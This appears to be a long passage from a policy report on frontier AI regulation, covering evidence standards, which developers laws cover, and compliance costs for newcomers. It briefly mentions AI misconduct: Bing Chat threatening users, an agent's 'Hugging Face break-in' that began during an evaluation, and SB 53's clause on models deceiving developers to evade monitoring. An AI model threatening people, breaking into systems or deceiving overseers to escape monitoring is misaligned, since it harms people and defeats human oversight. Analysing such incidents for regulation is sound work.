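More recent versions of this position require less evidence. Bommasani and colleagues argue in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025) that policy should help generate evidence as well as follow it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after the veto, accepts simulations, modelling and adversarial tests as evidence, alongside harms that have already happened. By that standard, AISI's network test would count as evidence even though it harmed no real company.

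In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell object that the available evidence is biased, partly because companies choose what to publish. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on it. Companies also have a reason not to write problems down, since lawyers warn them that an engineer's email about a possible defect can lose a lawsuit. Requiring strong evidence before any regulation therefore rewards companies for keeping poor records.

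A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it, which made engineers more willing to neglect warnings. Industries sometimes delay action deliberately, as tobacco and fossil fuel companies did by insisting for decades that the science was too uncertain to justify it.

Casper and colleagues also complain that the 2024 article did not disclose the industry ties of five of its seventeen authors, one of whom was a vice president at Meta. The article should have disclosed those ties, but they do not make its argument wrong.

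In reply, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a nutrition label is a process rule. Not knowing whether an ingredient is harmful may be a reason to postpone banning it, but it is no reason to leave it off the label. They list 15 process policies for AI, including registering models, commissioning independent risk assessments and reporting incidents. In February 2025, they found that the United States had fully implemented only one of them, a government institute for studying AI.

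They seem right about disclosure, and the other side now largely agrees. They also concede that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to delay substantive rules. The remaining dispute is mostly about what to do when evidence of a severe harm is suggestive but incomplete. They are less convincing about the burden on companies. They call the downside of accidentally making some companies file registration paperwork "practically negligible", which is fair for one form. But their list contains nine documentation requirements, which together could occupy much of a small company's staff.

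### From disclosure to binding rules

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei defended starting with disclosure rules and moving to binding ones as the risks become clearer. He argued that in 2023 and 2024 people could foresee that AI might help someone build a biological weapon, but not exactly how the danger would appear or how best to test for it. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents. Lawmakers could later use what they learned to write narrower and stricter rules.

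By June he thought that time had come, mainly because Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models pose real risks to cybersecurity. He proposed that qualified outsiders test models above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. He also proposed that the government have the power to block a model with unacceptable results.

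Amodei admitted that rules fixed too early can direct effort at the wrong risks, as Anthropic had repeatedly seen with its own voluntary safety policy. He wrote that when a company commits itself to a rigid list of requirements, those that matter very little can easily take up 95 percent of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. A company can revise its own policy fairly quickly, but changing a law is much harder.

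This admission creates a difficulty for his own proposal. He treated the cyber risk as already present, but wrote only that biological risks may soon follow and that serious risks from autonomous AI may not be far behind. His sequence seems to call for binding rules on cyberattacks and further disclosure on the rest, yet he proposed binding tests for all four risks at once. The best defence is that waiting too long for evidence about a pandemic would be a mistake nobody could correct. The Hugging Face break-in a month later suggests that he was not premature about loss of control.

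Waiting is also riskier when AI improves quickly. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could reliably complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At the faster rate, that length would grow about thirtyfold while a legislature spent two years on a bill. Requiring disclosure first and adding binding rules later can work only if lawmakers decide in advance which findings will trigger the binding rules. They should also let a regulator change the tests without a new law, so that developers do not spend years on work that hardly matters.

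### Matching the rule to the evidence

Stronger restrictions need stronger evidence. The steps below are one way for a legislature to match restrictions to evidence, with the duties from earlier steps staying in place at each later one.

| Evidence of the hazard | Strongest rule it supports |
| --- | --- |
| A credible account of how the harm could happen, with few measurements | Disclosure, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers |
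| Tests in which models show a dangerous skill, but little knowledge of how much it would help a real attacker | Mandatory testing, with results available to the regulator |
| Realistic trials or simulations in which a model adds substantially to what attackers can already do | Working safeguards before release, and power to block models without them |
| Evidence that serious harm would remain even with the best available safeguards | No general release, with a date for review |
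| Evidence that every additional holder adds serious risk, however careful that holder is | Limits on who may build or hold the model, for as long as the evidence supports them |

The evidence on cyberattacks is strong enough to require safeguards before release. The Zero Energy test was realistic enough to show a large added capability, despite the router error. It does not justify limiting who may hold the models, because AISI tested them without safeguards and so did not measure how much harm would remain with safeguards on. Open-weight models may need stricter rules when they reach the same capability, since their developers cannot keep safeguards in place.

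For now, loss of control warrants mandatory testing. The Hugging Face attack is better evidence than a simulation in one respect, because it really happened, but regulators can't determine which safeguards are adequate until they know how often agents behave this way.

How much evidence a rule needs depends partly on how severe the hazard is. On its strength alone, the biology evidence would also support only mandatory testing, but Amodei points out that biological attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and that the resulting catastrophe could be much worse than a cyberattack. A legislature could reasonably require safeguards against biological misuse one step earlier than the strength of the evidence would justify, provided that it treats the rule as provisional and pays for better evidence. The obvious study to fund first is a larger version of the trial by Hong and colleagues,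 with current models and enough participants to detect a doubling in the odds of success.

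## Choosing which developers a rule covers

After deciding how strict a rule should be, a legislature has to decide whom the rule binds. The test for this, called the coverage trigger, can depend on how someone uses an AI system, the model, the company that made the model, or a combination of these. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, counts the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

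The ideal trigger would cover every model that poses the hazard and no others, but it also has to be practical. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, includes good criteria for judging any trigger. It requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the answer.

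### Triggers based on use

A use trigger covers anyone who applies AI to a listed purpose, such as hiring or lending. It applies whatever model they use, including a small or old one, and it goes out of date slowly because these purposes change more slowly than models do. It works badly for catastrophic hazards, because someone making a pathogen would ignore a requirement to file an impact assessment, and an ordinary user has little chance of noticing that a model learned during training to deceive people.

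Use triggers can also reach much further than lawmakers expect. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services, and it defined a "decision" very broadly. A company that advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment because the site's algorithm chose who saw the advertisement. Businesses that use AI are the first to bear the cost of such a rule. Developers lose sales if the paperwork deters those businesses, and small developers are probably less able to help customers with it.

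### Triggers based on the model

Most model triggers use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Developers plan their compute in advance, so they can usually predict whether a rule will cover them. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, set its threshold at 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research had found models above this threshold especially likely to be dangerous. Most supporters treated the threshold as a rough way to capture the next generation of models.

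The training-compute threshold soon became a worse guide to a model's capabilities. Shortly after the veto, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, and almost certainly fell below the threshold. Models like these also do better when they use more computing power to answer, which a count of training operations leaves out.

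A compute threshold can go out of date as computing gets cheaper, because ordinary models then exceed it and their developers take on duties meant for frontier developers. It can also go out of date as training methods improve, because dangerous models can then be trained with too little compute to reach it. This second change helps the developers that train most efficiently, some of which may be small.

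Lawmakers also have to decide what counts as training. Suppose a developer uses 7×10^25 operations on its main training run, 2×10^25 on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and another 2×10^25 to have an older model write practice problems. The total is 9×10^25 without the practice problems and 1.1×10^26 with them, so a threshold of 10^26 covers the model only if the practice problems count. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask whether to count failed runs, or learning that continues after a model's release. They worry that states will answer differently and that companies will arrange their training to stay just below the threshold.

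A law could instead cover any model that shows a dangerous capability in testing, which suits a hazard-specific rule. But a developer can't know before training whether its model will be covered, and the tests have to be replaced as models become more capable. Ball and Ramakrishnan's best objection is that developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities if finding one brought them under the law. The law would therefore need a separate requirement that developers run the tests.

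Finding one number for general capability is harder. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the data but objected to relying on the measure. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the reply, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and its later o3 had 0.902 (lower is better), yet o3 scored 149 on a capability index that Anthropic uses, against 137 for GPT-4.5. A limit of 0.89 would have restricted GPT-4.5 but not the stronger o3. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that loss also depends on the training data and on how the text is split up, which makes it hard to compare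 companies.

### The case for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate companies partly because the other triggers are unreliable. They also argue that some serious risks don't come from any single model. A developer might vet its staff badly and hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or a foreign government might steal a secret training method. Testing the developer's models would reveal neither problem. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, if one is a skilled autonomous agent and the other is much weaker but knows restricted facts about pathogens.

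They compare banks with drug companies. A drug maker rarely does anything that makes a drug more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. A safe financial product can become risky overnight if the bank's procedures fail, so regulators supervise the bank. AI developers seem more like banks, since they keep changing their models and use some of them to build or monitor others.

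One proposed trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration. Such a trigger should need fewer updates than a compute threshold because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than their models. It also lets a regulator with few experts concentrate on a handful of firms. A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but banking and labour law already provide ways to treat jointly controlled firms as one.

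Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a small firm, or the publisher of an open-weight model, can pose the same hazard as a large developer, and they admit that they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier. They think a second set of company rules might work if only a few smaller firms had such models. If the models spread widely, they would want a massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure. They doubt that restrictions on possessing models would work for long without close international cooperation, and think they would threaten personal liberty. Even if dangerous models were widespread, they would still want the largest developers regulated, because the most advanced models would pose risks of their own.

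This is a good argument for a company trigger, but not for using it alone. A company trigger follows the frontier as it moves, but a pathogen doesn't become less dangerous when a better model comes out. A model that could help a beginner make a pathogen this year could still do so in two years, when a much smaller company may be able to build a similar model.

### What the existing laws cover

The California, New York and Illinois laws all use criteria for both the model and the company to determine which developers they cover. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The main differences from California's law are faster incident reports in New York (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026) and compulsory audits in Illinois (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The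 European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses only criteria for the model to determine which general-purpose AI falls in its strictest tier, for models with "systemic risk".

| Law | Who is covered | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers: anyone who has used more than 10^26 operations to train a general-purpose model. Large frontier developers: those that also had over $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting affiliates | All: a short report on each new frontier model; critical incidents reported within 15 days. Large only: a published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments, and fines of up to $1 million per violation |
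| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | A published safety framework; critical incidents reported within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Similar to California's, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk tier | Providers of models above 10^25 operations, whatever their revenue, and of others that the Commission designates | Evaluating models and reducing systemic risks; reporting serious incidents; cybersecurity |

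A model above the EU threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider can argue that it does not, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that it considers equally capable. Releasing a model's weights openly does not exempt it from this tier. The Act's recitals also count the compute used to generate synthetic training data. SB 53 lists the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but does not mention synthetic data, so the same model could have different compute totals under the two laws.

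SB 53 is narrower than its sponsors first intended. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments meant to answer opponents raised the revenue floor from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the compute threshold, and removed the state attorney general's power to adjust the law by regulation. The yearly review can only recommend new definitions, so the compute threshold stays at 10^26 until the legislature changes it.

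### Models below the threshold

Kaplan disclosed on December 4, 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations, and many had used considerably fewer. Some of them had advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates had typically been too high. Compute therefore does badly on California's question of whether outsiders can check the answer. Developers usually keep such figures secret from competitors, so a regulator that relies on compute needs access to the developers' records.

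*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, has confirmed that the figure includes all training after the first stage. That covers reinforcement learning, which SB 53 counts, so most of the year's Claude models are not "frontier models" under California law.

This doesn't release Anthropic from SB 53. A company becomes a frontier developer by training a single model above the line, and one commenter on backslashN's post guesses that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, were above it. But most of the law's duties, including the safety framework and release reports, apply only to frontier models. SB 53 encourages but doesn't require developers to report incidents involving smaller models. Its whistleblower protections, however, cover a frontier developer's general-purpose models of any size. Anthropic's system cards include safety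 results even for its small Haiku 5.5 model, but the law would let a company publish less about its smaller models.

SB 53 therefore selects companies partly by size and then limits most of their duties to certain models. As an intermediate step, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested that training one large model should bring a company under the law, with its duties then covering all its risky activities. If California made that change, Kaplan's figure would hardly affect Anthropic's obligations. New York's law uses the same compute threshold, so New York would have to make the same change to get the same result.

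McCandlish argued that relying on the 10^26 FLOP threshold alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. A lower threshold might not have covered it either. SB 53 treats loss of control as a critical incident only when it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Nobody was hurt in the break-in, and it began during an evaluation, so lawyers could argue about whether OpenAI would have had to report it even if the model had been much larger.

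The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's, so it probably covers many of the Claude models that California's misses. But Kaplan gave only an upper limit, and "considerably fewer" than 10^26 could mean fewer than 10^25 for some models. The EU rule would cover those only if the Commission designated them individually.

### Anthropic's proposal

In June 2026, six months before Kaplan's disclosure, Anthropic proposed a federal law with a lower compute threshold. According to The Decoder, it would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The law would include the outside tests and blocking power that Amodei called for. It would also require these developers to publish safety frameworks and regular risk reports, and to report serious incidents to a government agency. Anthropic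 also proposed reviewing the criteria at least once a year and eventually replacing the compute threshold with one based on capability.

Anthropic's proposal improves on SB 53 by using a spending test to cover rich companies that sell very little. Under SB 53, a lab that had raised $5 billion and had no product would count as small, however powerful its models, and would face only the lighter duties, with no fines. The proposal also counts only revenue from AI, whereas SB 53 counts all the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, so a twenty-person lab owned by a supermarket chain could count as a large frontier developer.

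Dividing the threshold by ten gains only limited time. The commenter on backslashN's post guesses that new methods in 2026 made training about three times as efficient. If that happened every year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need fewer than 10^25 in a little over two years. The yearly review is therefore essential, and the agency should have the power to change the threshold. California's experience suggests that this power is one of the first things opponents will try to remove.

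The threshold seems more likely to disadvantage Anthropic than to favor it. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so lowering the threshold would cover more of Anthropic's models than of theirs, though he admits he can't see their figures. The minimums for revenue and spending also spare small newcomers the proposal's costs.

### Three developers with equally dangerous models

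A hypothetical case shows how much the choice of trigger matters. Three developers release models that give a beginner equal help with a biological weapon.

- Harbour is a large closed lab with $10 billion in AI revenue and $6 billion in research spending. Its new model took 8×10^25 operations, and it has previously trained a larger one with 2×10^26.
- Finch has forty employees, $20 million in revenue and $150 million in research spending. It matched Harbour's model with 3×10^25 operations, and customers can use the model only through Finch's own servers.
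- Meadow publishes its models' weights. It has $60 million in revenue and $400 million in research spending, and its new model took 1.2×10^26 operations.

| Trigger | Harbour | Finch | Meadow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Company covered, but most duties skip this model | Not covered | Light duties, no fines |
| EU AI Act | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Anthropic's proposal | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
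| Over $1 billion in research spending | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Result of a biological-misuse test | Covered | Covered | Covered |

Meadow's release is probably the most dangerous, because Meadow cannot recall the weights. Yet Anthropic's proposal and the spending trigger cover only Harbour, which has the most staff to deal with misuse. California's law covers Meadow, but requires little more than a short description of the model and reports of critical incidents.

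The EU covers all three in this example, but it gives Finch much the same duties as a company with five hundred times its revenue. This result also depends on the numbers chosen. If Finch had needed only 9×10^24 operations, the EU would have covered it only after the Commission noticed and designated its model. The misuse test would still cover Finch, provided that someone were required to run it.

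Suppose another small firm downloads Meadow's model, removes its refusals with a few days of further training, and publishes the result. SB 53 would not treat that firm as a frontier developer, because a frontier developer must itself have used the large amount of compute. This spares thousands of harmless businesses that adapt open models, but the firm that removed the safeguards also has no duties under the law.

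### Are revenue floors a mistake?

One criticism of a revenue floor is that it spares newcomers, so companies with equally dangerous models face different rules. Lawmakers mostly intend this effect, and SB 53's findings include the aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, the legal scholar Salib (2025) defended a similar floor in SB 1047 and an early version of the RAISE Act. Both bills applied to companies spending at least about $100 million on training. Salib argued that very few start-ups have budgets that large, and that those that do can probably afford to write a safety plan and follow it.

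Salib is right about safety plans, but the case is weaker for audits and other expensive duties. A revenue floor keeps those duties from becoming a barrier to entry and lets a company grow before it has to comply. However, a company with revenue just under $500 million has some reason to delay its growth or sell itself to a larger rival that already complies. Legislators could reduce that incentive by phasing the duties in over a range of revenue. A fixed dollar floor will also cover more companies each year as the industry grows, so it needs reviewing.

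The other, more serious charge is that revenue floors leave dangerous small developers uncovered. The California Legislature conceded much of it in the findings of SB 53, writing that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation. Leaving the problem for later was reasonable in 2025, when Ball and Ramakrishnan counted only five to ten American firms at the frontier, each spending hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Kaplan's disclosure makes the problem harder to postpone, because if a frontier model needs less compute than outsiders believed, more companies can afford to build one.

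Abolishing the floors would impose every duty on every developer in order to catch a few. A better law would use different triggers for different duties. Company-wide duties, such as audits and checks on staff, would depend on revenue or research spending. The duty to have working safeguards against a named hazard would depend on the model's capability, regardless of who built it. To stop developers from avoiding the capability test, the law could require a short standard screening of every new model above a low compute line, perhaps 10^24 operations, and the government could pay for small developers' screenings. Compute would then determine only which models are screened, so an imperfect threshold would do less damage.

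Open-weight developers would need to take the test before publication, since a bad result afterwards would come too late. The same limit applies to the emergency power that a California state review recommended in November 2026. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials could halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that worked and withdraw the order once the danger passed. If the power covered developers of every size, it would be a useful last resort for a company like Finch, which runs its model on its own servers. But even if Meadow obeyed the same order immediately, thousands of copies of its model would keep running.

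## Choosing the duties and counting their cost to newcomers

After a legislature has chosen which developers to cover, it has to decide what they must do. Most laws and proposals combine some of five duties: disclosure, incident reporting, outside audits, approval before release, and liability for harm. Some of these duties cost more as a company sells more. Others cost every company about the same amount, which takes a much larger share of revenue from a newcomer with few sales.

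| Duty | What it does for safety | What it can miss | How the cost behaves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | Lets outsiders see and criticise a developer's precautions | A bad plan that the developer publishes and follows | Almost entirely fixed |
| Incident reporting | Warns regulators and other developers about failures | Incidents that nobody notices | Fixed cost of monitoring, plus more reports as use grows |
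| Outside audit | Catches a developer that breaks its promises | Whatever the auditor need not examine | Mostly fixed, rising with the number of models |
| Approval before release | Stops a dangerous model before the public can use it | Dangers that tests don't reveal | Fixed, plus the cost of waiting |
| Liability | Gives developers a financial reason to prevent harm | Harm larger than the developer can pay for | Grows with use and with harm |

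### What the duties require in practice

Disclosure takes about as much work for a company with a thousand customers as for one with a hundred million. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* explains that under SB 53, a developer's safety framework must cover internal governance, the security of unreleased model weights and incident response, and the developer must review it every year.

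Incident reporting costs more when deadlines are short. New York's 72-hour deadline uses a "reasonable belief" standard, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), so a developer can't wait until it is certain. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. To meet such deadlines, a twenty-person start-up needs someone available to investigate at short notice, just as a large company does.

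How much an audit adds depends on what the auditor checks. Illinois will require yearly audits in which neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the developer must also publish a high-level summary, and describes the audits as examining a model's risks and safeguards. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* describes a narrower duty, in which the auditor verifies that a developer has followed its own published framework but does not judge whether the safeguards are adequate. If that reading is right, a developer that promised only to "consider" biological risks could pass easily. An auditor who tested the models would protect the public better but would charge more.

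Requiring approval before release gives the best protection against a dangerous open-weight model, but it may hurt newcomers most by delaying their first sales. A start-up that spends $5 million a month and has nothing to sell loses $15 million during a three-month review, while an established rival goes on selling its previous model. A firm deadline for the regulator would limit this loss. The federal government has so far not required approval. According to a Hoover Institution paper, the June 2026 executive order on voluntary model sharing explicitly rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

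### How a fixed cost falls on small and large firms

Suppose a set of duties costs every covered developer $10 million a year. The table shows that cost as a share of revenue, with and without an exemption for companies earning less than $500 million.

| Annual revenue | Share without an exemption | Share with the exemption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $50 million | 20% | 0% |
| $500 million | 2% | 2% |
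| $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

Without the exemption, the burden on the smallest company is a thousand times the burden on the largest. A cost of 20 percent of revenue would wipe out most businesses' profit.

The exemption solves this problem but creates another just above the revenue threshold. A company that makes 10 cents of profit on each dollar of sales earns about $50 million when its revenue is slightly below $500 million. Once it crosses the threshold, it pays $10 million for compliance and keeps $40 million. Its profit doesn't return to $50 million until revenue reaches $600 million, so anywhere in between it would have earned more by staying just below the threshold. A company that doubles its sales every few months will pass through that range too quickly for this to matter much, but a slower-growing one could spend years there.

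A gradual phase-in avoids a sudden jump in cost. A company can't buy part of an audit, but the government could refund the whole bill at $500 million in revenue, half of it at $750 million and none at $1 billion. In that range, the company would pay 2 cents more for each extra dollar of revenue and keep 8 of the 10 cents of profit on it, so growth would always increase its profit.

The way a government funds its regulator also affects how much smaller developers pay. Under the New York and Illinois laws, large developers pay assessments towards the regulator's costs, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated that a proposed commission to oversee certain frontier companies would cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year, which fees, assessments and penalties would generally cover.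 If ten developers split a $30 million bill equally, one with $600 million in revenue would pay $3 million. If they split it in proportion to revenue and their combined revenue was $100 billion, the same company would pay $180,000.

### What compliance might actually cost

The $10 million figure is only an illustration, and real estimates are scarce. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 covers costs to the state, such as enforcing the whistleblower protections. The EU's code of practice gives no figure either, and states only that assessing and reducing systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources". According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Most newcomers would therefore face only the chapters on transparency and copyright.

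The most detailed estimate comes from The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which estimated the cost of complying with a strict draft of the EU's rules. For a model trained with 10^24 operations, it counted about €360,000 for an internal evaluation team, €100,000 for outside evaluation, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. Together, these come to 1.34 percent of the estimated €61 million investment in such a model. For a model a hundred times larger, compliance would cost 0.07 percent of an estimated investment of about €2 billion.

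The Future Society wanted stricter rules and called these costs negligible. But its own figures show that fixed costs take a larger share of smaller budgets. Investment grows about 33-fold between the two models, while the compliance cost grows only about 70 percent. The investment figures are also high, because they assume that a developer buys its own chips and spends €41 million a year on staff whatever the model's size. If a start-up building the smaller model spent only €10 million on staff, compliance would take about 2.8 percent of its budget. For the larger model, *SB 53 FAQs* reports a much lower estimate of computing costs, in the high tens of millions of dollars, and compliance would be roughly 2 percent of that. Even so, a company that can raise $80 million for a training run can probably raise another $2 million.

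Smaller projects may face a much larger relative cost. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models and could add up to 17 percent to development costs. It argues that such costs give companies a reason to look for ways around the Act while obeying its letter.

Paperwork alone probably costs much less than $10 million. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) examines a proposed federal rule that would have required developers of advanced models to send quarterly reports to the Commerce Department. The official estimate was 333 hours a year for each of 15 companies, which trade groups said was far too low. Rinehart asked three chatbots to play compliance officers, and their first-year estimates ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. He concluded that official figures tend to be too low,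 but estimates that differ fourfold are a weak basis for correcting them. He also cites a government review of paperwork estimates that found huge errors in both directions.

Even 1,140 hours of a lawyer's time, at the $100 an hour used in a California study, would cost $114,000. The highest figure Rinehart quotes for the reporting rule, from a technology executive, was $815,500 a year. For a company with $50 million in annual revenue, that is 1.6 percent of revenue. Any total cost close to $10 million would therefore have to come mostly from audits, security, testing or delay.

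Testing costs vary widely with the method. Running a model against AISI's simulated network is cheap, although building the network must have cost far more. A laboratory trial like the one by Hong and colleagues would cost more than many start-ups could afford. If a government paid once for such networks and trials and let every developer use the results, newcomers would get the same evidence without each paying for it.

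### What happened under European privacy law

The best evidence on how a broad technology rule affects small firms comes from privacy law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018 and applies to any company that handles EU residents' personal data, wherever the company is based.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked more than 27,000 leading websites' use of outside technology suppliers, such as those providing advertising tools. In the week after enforcement began, the websites' use of these suppliers fell by 15 percent for EU residents. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration in the supplier market rose by 17 percent. Most of the increase came from suppliers that used personal data, and from the growing relative shares of suppliers owned by Facebook and Google.

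Johnson and colleagues found that both changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, except among advertising suppliers, which regulators had scrutinised most. Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, in *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration rose. Websites cut their connections to suppliers even when they served non-EU audiences and the law did not bind them.

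The results for mobile apps look much worse. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between July 2016 and October 2019. About a third of the available apps left when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2 percent. In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

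Janßen and colleagues explain these losses with a simple model in which a developer launches an app if its expected revenue exceeds the fixed cost of building it. The GDPR raised that cost and also reduced revenue, partly by making targeted advertising harder, so some apps were no longer worth launching. The developer of an existing app already knew its revenue and only had to compare it with the cost of complying.

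Developers can't predict which apps will succeed, so the rule eliminated future hits as well as apps that few people would have wanted. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total. Janßen and colleagues estimated that the value consumers get from apps would eventually fall by 32 percent.

These numbers are probably too high. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that the study had no control group and left out a key variable, so it likely overestimated how many apps the GDPR drove out. Janßen and colleagues acknowledge that apps unaffected by the law are hard to find because it reaches developers everywhere. The survey doesn't have this problem with timing, but it relies on developers' accounts of their own decisions.

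Two of these mechanisms seem likely to operate in AI. A fixed cost for each model will discourage some launches, and nobody can tell in advance which start-up's model would have been important. Business customers may also prefer well-known suppliers when they are unsure what the law requires. A hospital that is responsible for the model it uses may choose OpenAI over a start-up with an equally safe product.

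The effect on frontier AI developers should be smaller, though. Many apps cost little to build, so even a modest legal bill could exceed what they would earn, whereas a frontier model costs tens of millions of dollars or more. The GDPR also restricted a source of revenue, while a biological-misuse test does not restrict revenue from a model that passes. Finally, the GDPR has no revenue threshold like SB 53's. A halving of new entrants would be a more realistic fear if a state imposed full audits on everyone who adapts an open model.

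### How a weak rule on application companies can lower safety

Regulators also have to decide how to divide duties between the developer of a general model and the companies that build products on it. For example, a medical software company might adapt a large developer's model to summarise doctors' notes and sell the resulting software to hospitals. Because the software company knows the hospitals best, regulating only that company may seem natural.

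Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show that this can make the product less safe. Their paper, later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, models the choice as a game with three moves. First, the regulator announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The model developer then decides how much to invest in safety and in performance. Finally, the software company sees those investments, adds its own and sells the product, and the two companies share the revenue.

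In their simplest example, each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, which the companies split equally. The cost of a company's safety investment is the square of its size, so each extra unit costs more than the last. With no regulation, each company invests 0.25 in safety and the finished product reaches 0.5. Each company gets 0.25 in revenue from that safety and pays 0.0625 for its share of it, for a profit of 0.1875. (Performance works the same way but separately, so it can be ignored here.)

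Now suppose the law requires the software company to sell a product with safety of at least 0.4. The product already exceeds this minimum, but the developer knows that the software company must reach 0.4 whatever happens. If the developer invests nothing, it still gets half the revenue, or 0.2, which is better than 0.1875. The software company then has to supply all the safety itself, at a cost of 0.16, and its profit from safety falls to 0.04. It does only what the law requires, so the product's safety drops from 0.5 to 0.4.

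This happens in the example with any minimum above 0.375 and below 0.5. If the minimum is lower, the developer prefers to keep contributing. If it is higher than 0.5, the product becomes safer than it was without the rule, unless the software company gives up. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule of this kind backfires whenever costs are quadratic, as they are here, and both companies would have invested in both safety and performance without regulation. They also find that regulating only the developer never backfires in this way.

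Rules on both companies can leave everyone better off. Suppose the developer must supply safety of 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1. Each company then pays 0.25 and receives 0.5 in revenue, so its profit from safety rises from 0.1875 to 0.25 while the product becomes twice as safe. The companies could not have achieved this with a promise alone. Each gets only half the revenue from the safety it pays for, so without a legal requirement it would be tempted to cut its own contribution and rely on the other's.

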